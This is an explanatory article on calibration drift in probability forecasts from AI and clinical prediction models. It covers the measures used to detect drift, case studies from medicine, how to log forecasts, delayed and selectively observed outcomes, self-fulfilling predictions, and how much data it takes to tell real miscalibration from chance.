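# Calibration drift in AI probability estimates and how overseers should weight recent errors

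## What calibration is and how it drifts

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an AI system gives each of 100 claims an 80% probability and about 80 turn out true, its 80% forecasts are calibrated. If only 65 turn out true, the forecasts are overconfident, and anyone who relies on them runs more risk than they think. Calibration applies to any source of probabilities, such as a weather service, a language model that attaches a confidence to its answers, or a formula for a patient's risk of dying in surgery.

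A system can be calibrated when it goes into service and become miscalibrated later. *Calibration drift* is a change over time in how well a system's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It is a problem for the *overseer*, the person or body that decides whether and how people may use those probabilities, because the system may still give as many right answers as before. Much of the evidence on drift comes from medicine, where hospitals record each patient's outcome. Most of the models there are far simpler than a language model, but the same measures apply to both.

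### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A hypothetical system makes 200 forecasts a month, giving 100 events an 80% chance and another 100 a 20% chance. In January, 80 events in the first group and 20 in the second happen, so the system is calibrated. In June, only 70 in the first group and 10 in the second happen, so every probability it states is now ten percentage points too high.

The system's accuracy did not change between January and June. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes" and one below counts as a "no", the system was right 80 + 80 = 160 times out of 200 in January and 70 + 90 = 160 times out of 200 in June.

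Discrimination, the ability to rank likelier events above less likely ones, has not declined either. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With ties counted as half, the c-statistic is 0.80 in January and 0.81 in June. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability the system outputs would not change it.

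Poor calibration still affects anyone who acts on the probability itself. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUC 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk and QRISK2 did not. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk above 20%, they would select 110 men per 1,000 using QRISK2 and 206 using Framingham. Most of the extra treatment would result from Framingham's poor calibration.

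### How to measure it

The simplest tool for checking calibration is a *reliability diagram*, which medical writers call a calibration curve. It plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the estimates are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. June's two points, (0.8, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1), both lie below it, so the estimates were too high.

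*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the picture down to one number. Sort the $N$ forecasts into groups of similar probability, and let group $k$ hold $n_k$ forecasts with mean stated probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $\bar{o}_k$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k - \bar{o}_k\rvert .$$

June's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and January's is 0. With few forecasts, chance alone pushes ECE above zero. Evaluators often compute ECE on a system's confidence in whichever answer it favours, so that "20% yes" becomes "80% no". This can hide miscalibration. June's ECE would also be 0 by this method, because the overestimates of "yes" and the underestimates of "no" cancel, leaving 160 of the 200 favoured answers (80%) right.

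A low ECE also doesn't show that a system is useful. Suppose a forecaster had given every case in June a probability of 40%, which was the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event that month. Its ECE would be 0, but its forecasts would have provided no information about any particular case.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does penalise such a forecaster. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

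$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. When all forecasts in a group share the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

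Reliability measures calibration and, despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate $\bar{o}$, so it is higher for forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and peaks when the event happens half the time. The forecaster who always says 40% has reliability 0 and resolution 0, and scores 0.24.

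In the example, the system's Brier score was 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 in January and 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16 in June. The base rate fell from 50% to 40%, which made the outcomes slightly easier to predict and offset the loss in calibration. An overseer who tracked only the Brier score would therefore miss that loss.

The *logarithmic score* is the average penalty across forecasts, where the penalty is $-\ln p_i$ if the event happened and $-\ln(1-p_i)$ if it did not. An 80% forecast receives a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. A failed 99% forecast receives 4.61, and the penalty for a failed forecast grows without limit as the stated probability approaches certainty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score is therefore more sensitive than the Brier score to rare, very confident mistakes.

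Clinical researchers mostly use two further numbers, the *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope*. Both come from regressing the outcomes on the forecasts, expressed as log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(o=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p) .$$

The slope $b$ should be 1, and the intercept $a$, normally estimated with the slope held at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high overall. June's forecasts have an intercept of −0.62 and a slope of 1.10.

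The slope can show that forecasts are too extreme even when their average is right. Suppose a system makes equal numbers of forecasts at 80% and 20%, and two thirds of the first group and one third of the second come true. The average forecast matches the average outcome, so the intercept is 0. But the true odds for the 80% forecasts are 2 to 1, while the system gives 4 to 1, so the slope is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a real example, a model for deaths from Covid-19 that researchers checked in 24 cohorts across 16 countries. Its pooled c-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but its pooled slope was 0.50, and only 65 deaths occurred for every 100 it predicted.

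| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 forecasts at 80% | 80 | 70 |
| Events among 100 forecasts at 20% | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.62 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.10 |

(The exact ties in the Brier and logarithmic scores are an artefact of the round numbers: every forecast lies equally far from 50%, so both scores depend only on how many fell on the right side. In real records they would move a little, in either direction.)

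"Calibrated" can therefore mean several things, and *Calibration* distinguishes four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast equals the base rate. Weak calibration also requires a slope of 1. Moderate calibration is the everyday sense, in which 80% of the forecasts at 80% come true, and likewise at every other probability. An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee moderate calibration, because the curve can still bend away from the diagonal. Strong calibration requires the probability to be right for every combination of inputs, which the paper describes as utopian. A system without strong calibration is exposed to one of the most common causes of drift.

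### Why calibration drifts

The simplest cause of drift is a change in the base rate. Suppose the odds of every event halve for a reason the system's inputs don't capture. Events that had an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) now have a 67% chance (2 to 1), and those that had a 20% chance now have an 11% chance. The system still outputs 80% and 20%. It ranks cases as it did before and its calibration slope is still 1, but its intercept has dropped to ln 0.5, or −0.69.

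A change in the mix of cases can worsen calibration even when nothing changes within each kind of case. Suppose a system's 80% forecasts cover equal numbers of easy questions, where 90% come true, and hard questions, where 70% do. Together they average 80%, and the reliability diagram looks perfect. If users then start to ask hard questions three times as often as easy ones, the 80% forecasts come true only 75% of the time. Only a strongly calibrated system would be immune. A shift in the mix can also change the c-statistic, since similar cases are harder to rank.

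The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. For example, a risk factor can become less deadly when treatment improves. Van Calster and colleagues add two less obvious causes. First, if a clinic starts to record a predictor under a stricter protocol than the one used for the development data, the predictions can get worse even though the measurement is better. Second, the model's own success can make its predictions look too high. Doctors intervene on the patients it flags as high-risk, so fewer of them come to harm, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

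How much drift an overseer can repair depends on whether the overall level of the estimates has moved or the weights inside the model are out of date. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, an analysis of a Silesian intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, separates "level drift", which a new estimate of the baseline risk can correct, from "structural drift", where changes in the coefficients require re-estimating the model. Its findings show the risk of guessing which kind is present. When the researchers tested a fitted model on the later period, the slope stayed near 1 and only the intercept moved, because the associations between risk factors and death had shifted in partly compensating directions. Those associations alone would have suggested structural drift, since 15 of the 37 adjusted associations differed significantly between the earlier and later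 years.

That result comes from one registry, and changes offset each other like this only by luck. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports a simulation in which the case mix, the event rate and one predictor's association with the outcome all shifted together. Re-estimating only the intercept made the average forecast about right, but the median calibration slope was roughly 0.75, which means the individual forecasts were still too extreme.

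Finally, somebody may change the system. A provider may replace a language model with a newer version, or an operator may rewrite the prompt or add a search tool. The system that outputs 80% today may then have little in common with the one whose errors the overseer has on file, even if the product name is the same. Smaller changes, such as those in the data feeds, count too. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that missing inputs and delayed data were associated with a falling calibration slope in two of the systems, while patient demographics showed only weak and inconsistent associations in any of them. These are correlations, and they concern data feeds rather than model versions or prompts, but they suggest that an overseer who monitors only the population will miss some warning signs. Changes to the system are easier to date than a fall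 in the base rate, because somebody usually knows when they were made.

### Two long clinical records

EuroSCORE is a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after cardiac surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. In 2001 the model's average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Actual deaths therefore fell from roughly three quarters of the number predicted to not much more than a third. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

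The two lines moved in opposite directions because patients became riskier while care improved. Patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, more of them had had a recent heart attack, and the simpler bypass operations made up a shrinking share of the total. EuroSCORE accounted for these changes, so its estimates rose, but it could not account for improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. Surgeons may also have accepted riskier patients because care was better, in which case the improvements that made the predictions wrong also raised them.

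The successor, EuroSCORE II, was by contrast miscalibrated without drifting. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, followed it through 103,404 Dutch procedures from 2013 to 2019. It overestimated mortality throughout, again with good discrimination, but its performance did not change substantially over the seven years. Stable miscalibration is much easier to manage than drift, because a correction that works one year should still work the next.

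Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared methods for predicting whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each on admissions from 2004 to 2012. Over that time the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models maintained their discrimination, with a c-statistic of around 0.75, but overpredicted the risk.

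Overprediction grew each year for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the machine-learning models. The random forest (an average over many decision trees) and the neural network also stayed calibrated over a wider range of probabilities. Davis and colleagues link the general overprediction to the falling event rate, and the gap between methods to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. Flexible models can still drift, however. In her 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis found that calibration deteriorated under every method for both kidney injury and 30-day mortality. For mortality, one penalised form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

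Both records show slow drift, but drift can also be sudden. The Care Assessment Needs score estimates the 90-day risk of hospitalisation or death for more than 5 million US veterans. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated it for each December from 2016 to 2020. For December 2018, the mean prediction and the observed rate were both 3.9%. A year later, the mean prediction was still 3.9%, but the observed rate was 3.1%, in a window that ran into the first weeks of the pandemic. Among veterans whom the score placed in the high-risk group, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days in the first year of the study, and 14.3% in the last. Many of the score's inputs had also shifted, but the drift was just as large when the researchers retrained the model without those inputs, so they cannot fully explain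 it.

### Old errors and recent errors

In 2001, observed deaths were 73% (4.1/5.6) of those EuroSCORE predicted. Someone correcting its 2011 predictions could have scaled them down by that factor, but the average would have fallen only from 7.6% to 5.6%, still twice the true rate. The early errors were real and came from a large sample, but they reflected surgery as it was in 2001.

Recent errors come from the period overseers need to assess, but there are always few of them. For example, a language model might make 1,000 forecasts at 80%, of which 800 come true. The provider then replaces it with a new version, and 13 of that version's first 20 forecasts at 80% come true. The combined record is 813 out of 1,020, or 79.7%, which almost completely hides the new version's results. The new version's own rate is 65%, well below the forecast 80%, but a perfectly calibrated system would do that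 badly or worse about 9% of the time.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, observe that people updating a clinical model either add the new data to the old or use the recent data alone, that the choice is arbitrary, and that neither option is likely to be the best. Combining old and new data makes a model lag behind a trend. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated to the middle of that window, so it is about two and a half years out of date on its first day of use. The middle of a shorter window is closer to the present, but the window contains fewer outcomes.

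## Recording forecasts and waiting for outcomes

An overseer can weigh old errors against recent ones only if someone recorded the forecasts when they were made, in enough detail to score them later. Even with a careful log, late or missing outcomes can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated or hide real miscalibration. So can forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

### What to log

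Recording the event is harder than recording the probability, because two people who check the outcome months later have to reach the same answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language models as forecasters, specifies for each question the exact event, the source that will measure it and the date that settles it. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. Without the word "first", a later revision could turn a "yes" into a "no". The quarter had ended by 1 July, but the figure was not yet public, so this was still a forecast. The log therefore needs both the time of the forecast and the date on which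 the answer became public.

Questions also need a start date. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs question writers to ask whether something will happen between two dates, since otherwise an event from before the forecast might count. The wording rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguish "by June", which covers the whole period from now until June, from "in June", which covers only that month.

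A product's name is not enough to identify the system that made a forecast. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 was given the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness in how the model generates text, which is a reason to log the settings as well as the version.

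Inputs need to be logged when a forecast is made, because the database may change later. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside live medical records, tested 12 models in a "silent trial", recording their forecasts without letting them influence care. Their AUC was generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. One possible reason is that the live system lacked some data that had seemed to be available in the hospital's data warehouse.

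| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability | 35%, exactly as the system stated it |
| Event and source | First estimate of Q2 growth is above 0.6%; statistics office release |
| Time of forecast and deadline | 1 July, 09:30; 13 August |
| System | Model version, prompt, tools, settings |
| Inputs | Copy of what the system had in front of it |
| Type of case | Economics, six-week horizon |
| Action | Whether anyone saw the forecast, and what they did about it |

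Whoever records the outcome should not know the forecast, because someone who knows it can easily score a borderline case in the forecast's favour. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, planned a check of this kind for T-MACS, a decision aid for patients with chest pain in Greater Manchester. The outcome is a heart attack within 30 days. To validate the hospital codes, two investigators would judge each case independently, without seeing the T-MACS inputs or prediction, and a third would settle disagreements.

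### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a system answers 100 questions on the same day, each asking whether some event will happen within 100 days. It correctly gives each event a 30% probability, and the events that do happen are spread evenly across the period. By day 50, about 15 questions have resolved "yes". None has resolved "no", because a question can resolve "no" only at the deadline.

An overseer who scores only the resolved questions will find that all 15 events happened, though each was forecast at 30%, so a perfect forecaster's estimates look far too low. The Brier score on those questions is 0.49, but it will be 0.21 on the full set. Counting the 85 open questions as "no" instead gives an observed frequency of 15%, which makes the forecasts look twice as high as they should be. On day 100, the 70 "no" answers arrive all at once and the observed frequency becomes 30%.

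This also affects a running record that covers "everything that resolved lately". If the system answers the same number of such questions every day, early "yes" answers from new questions balance late "no" answers from old ones, and 30% of each day's resolutions are "yes". If the daily number of questions then doubles, that share rises to 39% after 50 days and about 46% just before day 100, even if the forecaster is perfect throughout. It drops back to 30% when the extra "no" answers start to arrive. The effect is worst for a new version of a system, because its record starts empty and would contain only "yes" answers for its first 100 days.

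Overseers can fix this by grouping questions by forecast date and scoring a group only after every deadline in it has passed, even if some questions resolve early. The log should therefore keep each question's original deadline after the question resolves.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) recommends much the same rule for tests on past questions, which is to use only those where the evaluator could by now have confirmed any possible answer. One published dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early as a "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had already resolved.

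Forecasts can take years to resolve, but the open questions can be used in the meantime. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at 41 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI milestones would arrive. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. Any milestone that was running late was still an open question, so the early resolutions alone don't show that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow. The post therefore also looked at how many of all 41 questions the forecasters would have expected to resolve by then. They had given four questions a 25–50% chance of resolving by that date, and one of the four did. That is consistent with good calibration, although four questions are too few to establish much.

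Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for trials that end while many patients are still alive, makes the same idea systematic. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of events that happen within $t$ days of the forecast is

$$\hat F(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of questions still open and under observation at the start of day $j$ after the forecast, and $d_j$ is the number that resolve "yes" on that day. Suppose the system answered 100 of the 100-day questions 100 days ago and another 100 fifty days ago. In their first 50 days, 30 of the 200 resolved "yes", so 85% stayed open. Only the older group has reached its second 50 days, in which 15 of its 85 open questions resolved "yes" and 82.4% stayed open. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.824 gives 0.70, so the estimated frequency is 30%, as it should be.

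The estimate is available earlier because it assumes that the newer questions will behave in their second 50 days as the older ones did. That assumption may be false if the system or the world has just changed. The method also doesn't suit events with a fixed date, such as elections, which can't resolve early.

Overseers can also track outcomes that arrive sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that hospitals with an algorithm for 30-day survival could monitor how well it predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. It proposes measuring this with the AUC, which would miss a loss of calibration that didn't change how the algorithm ranks patients by risk. To check calibration, the overseer would need the system to state a separate 5-day probability. For language models, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces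 a benchmark that draws 30 questions a day from the prediction market Polymarket, all due to resolve the next day.

Short-range questions give quick feedback, but only about short-range forecasting. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 one-week questions and 100 one-year questions, and that 80 of the first group and 60 of the second come true. Until the one-year questions resolve, the scored record contains only one-week questions, and the system looks perfectly calibrated. Once they resolve, the share that came true across all 200 questions is 70%.

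Published evaluations also include forecasts that have not yet resolved. When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested its system on data-based questions from ForecastBench, a live benchmark, only three of the eight horizons (7, 30 and 90 days) had resolved. One set of questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) has resolution dates as late as the end of 2050. Human forecasts provide little long-range data to use instead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few public, scored forecasts look more than about a year ahead. An overseer should therefore report calibration separately for each horizon and list it as unknown for the long ones until they have outcomes.

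### Outcomes for selected cases only

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank can't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a hospital doesn't know what a test would have shown in patients it never tested. If the missing cases differ from the others, the observed frequency is wrong even after every deadline has passed.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease. Doctors test the 40 who look most ill, and 14 of them (35%) have it. Six of the other 60 have it too, but nobody finds out. If the overseer counts only the tested patients, the model's 20% estimate looks much too low. If the overseer counts the untested patients as healthy, the frequency is 14% and the estimate looks too high.

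Testing a random sample of the remaining patients would fix this. If the hospital tests 20 of the 60 and finds two cases, each counts as three because it tested one in three, and the estimated total is 14 + 2 × 3 = 20. The T-MACS project avoided the problem more simply, by requiring two blood tests three hours apart for every patient.

Selection can also change when a model goes into service. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of risk prediction from health records, points out that doctors become far more likely to measure a model's inputs once the model is in clinical use. Patients with complete records may therefore differ before and after the model's introduction, and that difference can look like drift.

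### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A hospital model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. The warning prompts doctors to treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have the complication. Comparing the forecast with these outcomes makes the model appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

The models that prompt the most effective treatment may end up looking the least accurate, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. Clinical writers call such a model a "victim of its own success". If the hospital recalibrates the model on the outcomes of treated patients, future patients at the same risk may get a reassuring forecast and no treatment.

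Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect for a model whose true performance never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients who received the intervention by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of alerts followed by the predicted event was about 65% too low in relative terms.

Outcomes alone can't show whether the treatment or a model error explains the gap between the 40% forecast and the 20% observed rate. If the treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk was 40% and the model was right. If it cuts the risk by a quarter, the untreated risk was about 27% and the model's forecast was much too high. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists separating drift from the model's own influence as a problem that still needs research.

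Leaving out the treated patients does not solve the problem. Suppose doctors treat only the 50 patients who look worst, whose true risk is 60%, and leave the other 50, whose true risk is 20%. The average risk is still 40%, but the model's forecasts would again look twice as high as they should be if checked against only the untreated patients. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) lists restricting data by treatment status among the "causal blind spots" of prediction modelling. Statisticians can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but this requires enough such patients and records of why patients were treated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considered checking its model this way but found that its data met neither condition.

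Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, that gives (20 + 20) / 100 = 40%. Their method recovered the true performance in simulation. But it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and that estimate rests on the untestable assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also applies only to models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

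The most reliable evidence comes from cases where nobody saw the forecast. A silent trial provides such cases before launch. After launch, a hospital can withhold the output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that withholding it becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the tool. At the least, the log should record whether anyone acted on the forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that if doctors usually follow a model's recommendations, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success.

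A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, which may make the record look better than it should. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that takes over for the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. When the developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimate falls to 0%.

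Acting on a forecast can even make a bad forecast look calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk of death for a group of patients whose real risk with the usual treatment is 70%. Doctors decide that treatment is futile and withdraw it, and 90% of the patients die. The forecast looks perfectly calibrated to the overseer, but 20 more patients per 100 died than would have with the usual treatment.

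van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove some general results about this. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone, or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Some models harm patients under such a policy while ranking them as well as before, or better. In their hypothetical example, a hospital withdraws palliative radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours because the model predicts short survival. Those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner and the gap between the two groups widens, which improves the model's discrimination.

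They also prove that if a model was calibrated before the hospital used it to choose treatments, and is still calibrated afterwards, then for every type of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. If 40% of a group had the complication under the old policy, and 40% still have it under the new one, the new policy has not helped them. Unchanged calibration is therefore a bad sign for a model meant to prevent what it predicts. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient characteristic and nothing else changing. In a real hospital, a benefit from treatment and a rise in underlying risk could cancel out and leave calibration unchanged.

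The same problem arises outside medicine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study it in predictions of credit default, where a lender who responds to a forecast of high risk by charging a higher rate may make default more likely. The overseer has to decide whether the probability means how often the event happens when people respond to the forecast as they usually do, or how often it would happen if they did nothing. Ordinary outcome records can be used to estimate the first frequency. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) stresses that when a model changes its surroundings, the choice of target determines what data and assumptions the monitoring needs.

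### Monitoring without outcomes

While outcomes are missing, an overseer may be offered software that estimates a system's performance from the system's own confidence. The simplest method, *average confidence*, estimates accuracy as the mean of the system's stated confidence in its answers, so a mean of 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that this estimate is right on average if the system is calibrated. They then tested it and two related methods on synthetic data, in batches of 500 cases, raising the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. It worked very well for some models. In one scenario, the accuracy of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, fell from 92.2% to 86.9%, and average confidence stayed within about one percentage point of the true accuracy.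 In the same scenario, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, little better than chance. Average confidence was off by 26.8 points, close to the calibration error of 27.2 points. Across all the models, the correlation between the error in average confidence and the calibration error was at least 0.98, after the researchers had recalibrated the confidence scores on data from before the shift.

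Average confidence is therefore useful for estimating accuracy when there is independent reason to trust the system's calibration, but it can't show that the calibration is good. If answers given with 80% confidence start to be right only 65% of the time, their estimated accuracy stays at 80%. Kivimäki and colleagues warn against relying on any such estimator where the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed, and add that nobody can reliably detect such a change without outcomes.

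Overseers can also check forecasts for logical consistency without waiting for outcomes. If a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of those numbers is wrong. But passing the check proves little, since a system that answered 50% to everything would pass.

Input monitoring compares recent inputs with those from a reference period, and often does the same for the system's outputs. It is good at detecting broken inputs. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes how a hospital software update can retire a field that a model reads, or a new coding standard can change the meaning of its inputs. Staff who know about the update can remap the inputs beforehand, and monitoring may detect the changes they missed. It can also flag cases unlike any in the training data, and Kivimäki and colleagues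 recommend using it for this purpose alongside confidence-based estimates.

An input alarm is most useful for deciding which outcomes to check first, such as those of a new kind of case. It does not show that calibration has worsened, so retraining the system every time one goes off can waste effort. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about calibration. Monitoring EuroSCORE's inputs would have picked up the older and sicker patients but missed the better care that made its predictions wrong.

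## Telling miscalibration from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated system's stated probabilities will almost never match the observed frequencies exactly. The gap that chance alone can produce depends on the number of forecasts, how close their probabilities are to 0 or 1, and whether their outcomes share causes. The simplest case is a fixed batch of forecasts that the overseer checks once, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

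### Standard errors and sample sizes

Suppose a calibrated system makes 200 forecasts at 80%. Each outcome is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their average is 0.16/200, and the standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

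or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of such batches land within 1.96 standard errors of 80%, which is between 74.5% and 85.5%.

Now suppose the true frequency has dropped to 75%. An overseer who tests at the 5% level will conclude that something is wrong if the observed frequency is more than 1.96 standard errors from 80%. To catch the drop 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), the true frequency must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The five-point gap therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

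$$0.05 = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.16}{0.05^2} \approx 500 .$$

The standard error is slightly larger at 75%, which raises the answer to about 530. With only 200 outcomes, the overseer would detect the drop about 40% of the time. The number needed varies with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a ten-point drop takes about 125 outcomes and detecting a two-point drop takes about 3,100.

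Showing that a system has changed takes more data than showing that it is miscalibrated now, because the earlier batch is noisy too. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% between two batches takes about 1,100 outcomes in each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this two-batch calculation.

Forecasts at different probabilities can go into the same test. The expected number of events is the sum of the $p_i$, and its variance is the sum of the $p_i(1-p_i)$. In the June example, with 100 forecasts at 80% and 100 at 20%, the system predicted 100 events and 80 happened. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.16) = 5.7, so the shortfall is 3.5 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 2,500 batches.

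For small groups, the usual error bars are too narrow. They put the observed frequency into the formula for the standard error, so if all 20 forecasts in a group come true, the standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The paper recommends a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true frequency that a test on the observed count would not reject. For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the new model version, whose 80% forecasts came true 13 times out of 20, it runs from 43% to 82%, so the version might be well calibrated or badly overconfident.

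### Bias in expected calibration error

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance errors in different groups can't cancel. Suppose a calibrated system's 200 forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, with 20 in each. In the bin around 45%, the standard error is 11 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the average gap in that bin is about 9 points. In the bins at either end it is about 4. Averaging over all ten gives

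$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx 0.80 \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{20}} \approx 0.07 .$$

With 20,000 forecasts, every standard error is a tenth as large as with 200, and the ECE is about 0.007. An overseer who compares a month of 200 forecasts with a launch test of 20,000 will therefore see ECE rise tenfold even if the system hasn't changed.

June's ECE of 0.10 is also hard to interpret without the number of bins. If 200 forecasts were spread over ten bins, about one calibrated batch in twenty would reach 0.10 by chance. June's forecasts fell into only two bins of 100, where calibrated batches average 0.03 and reach 0.10 about once in a thousand.

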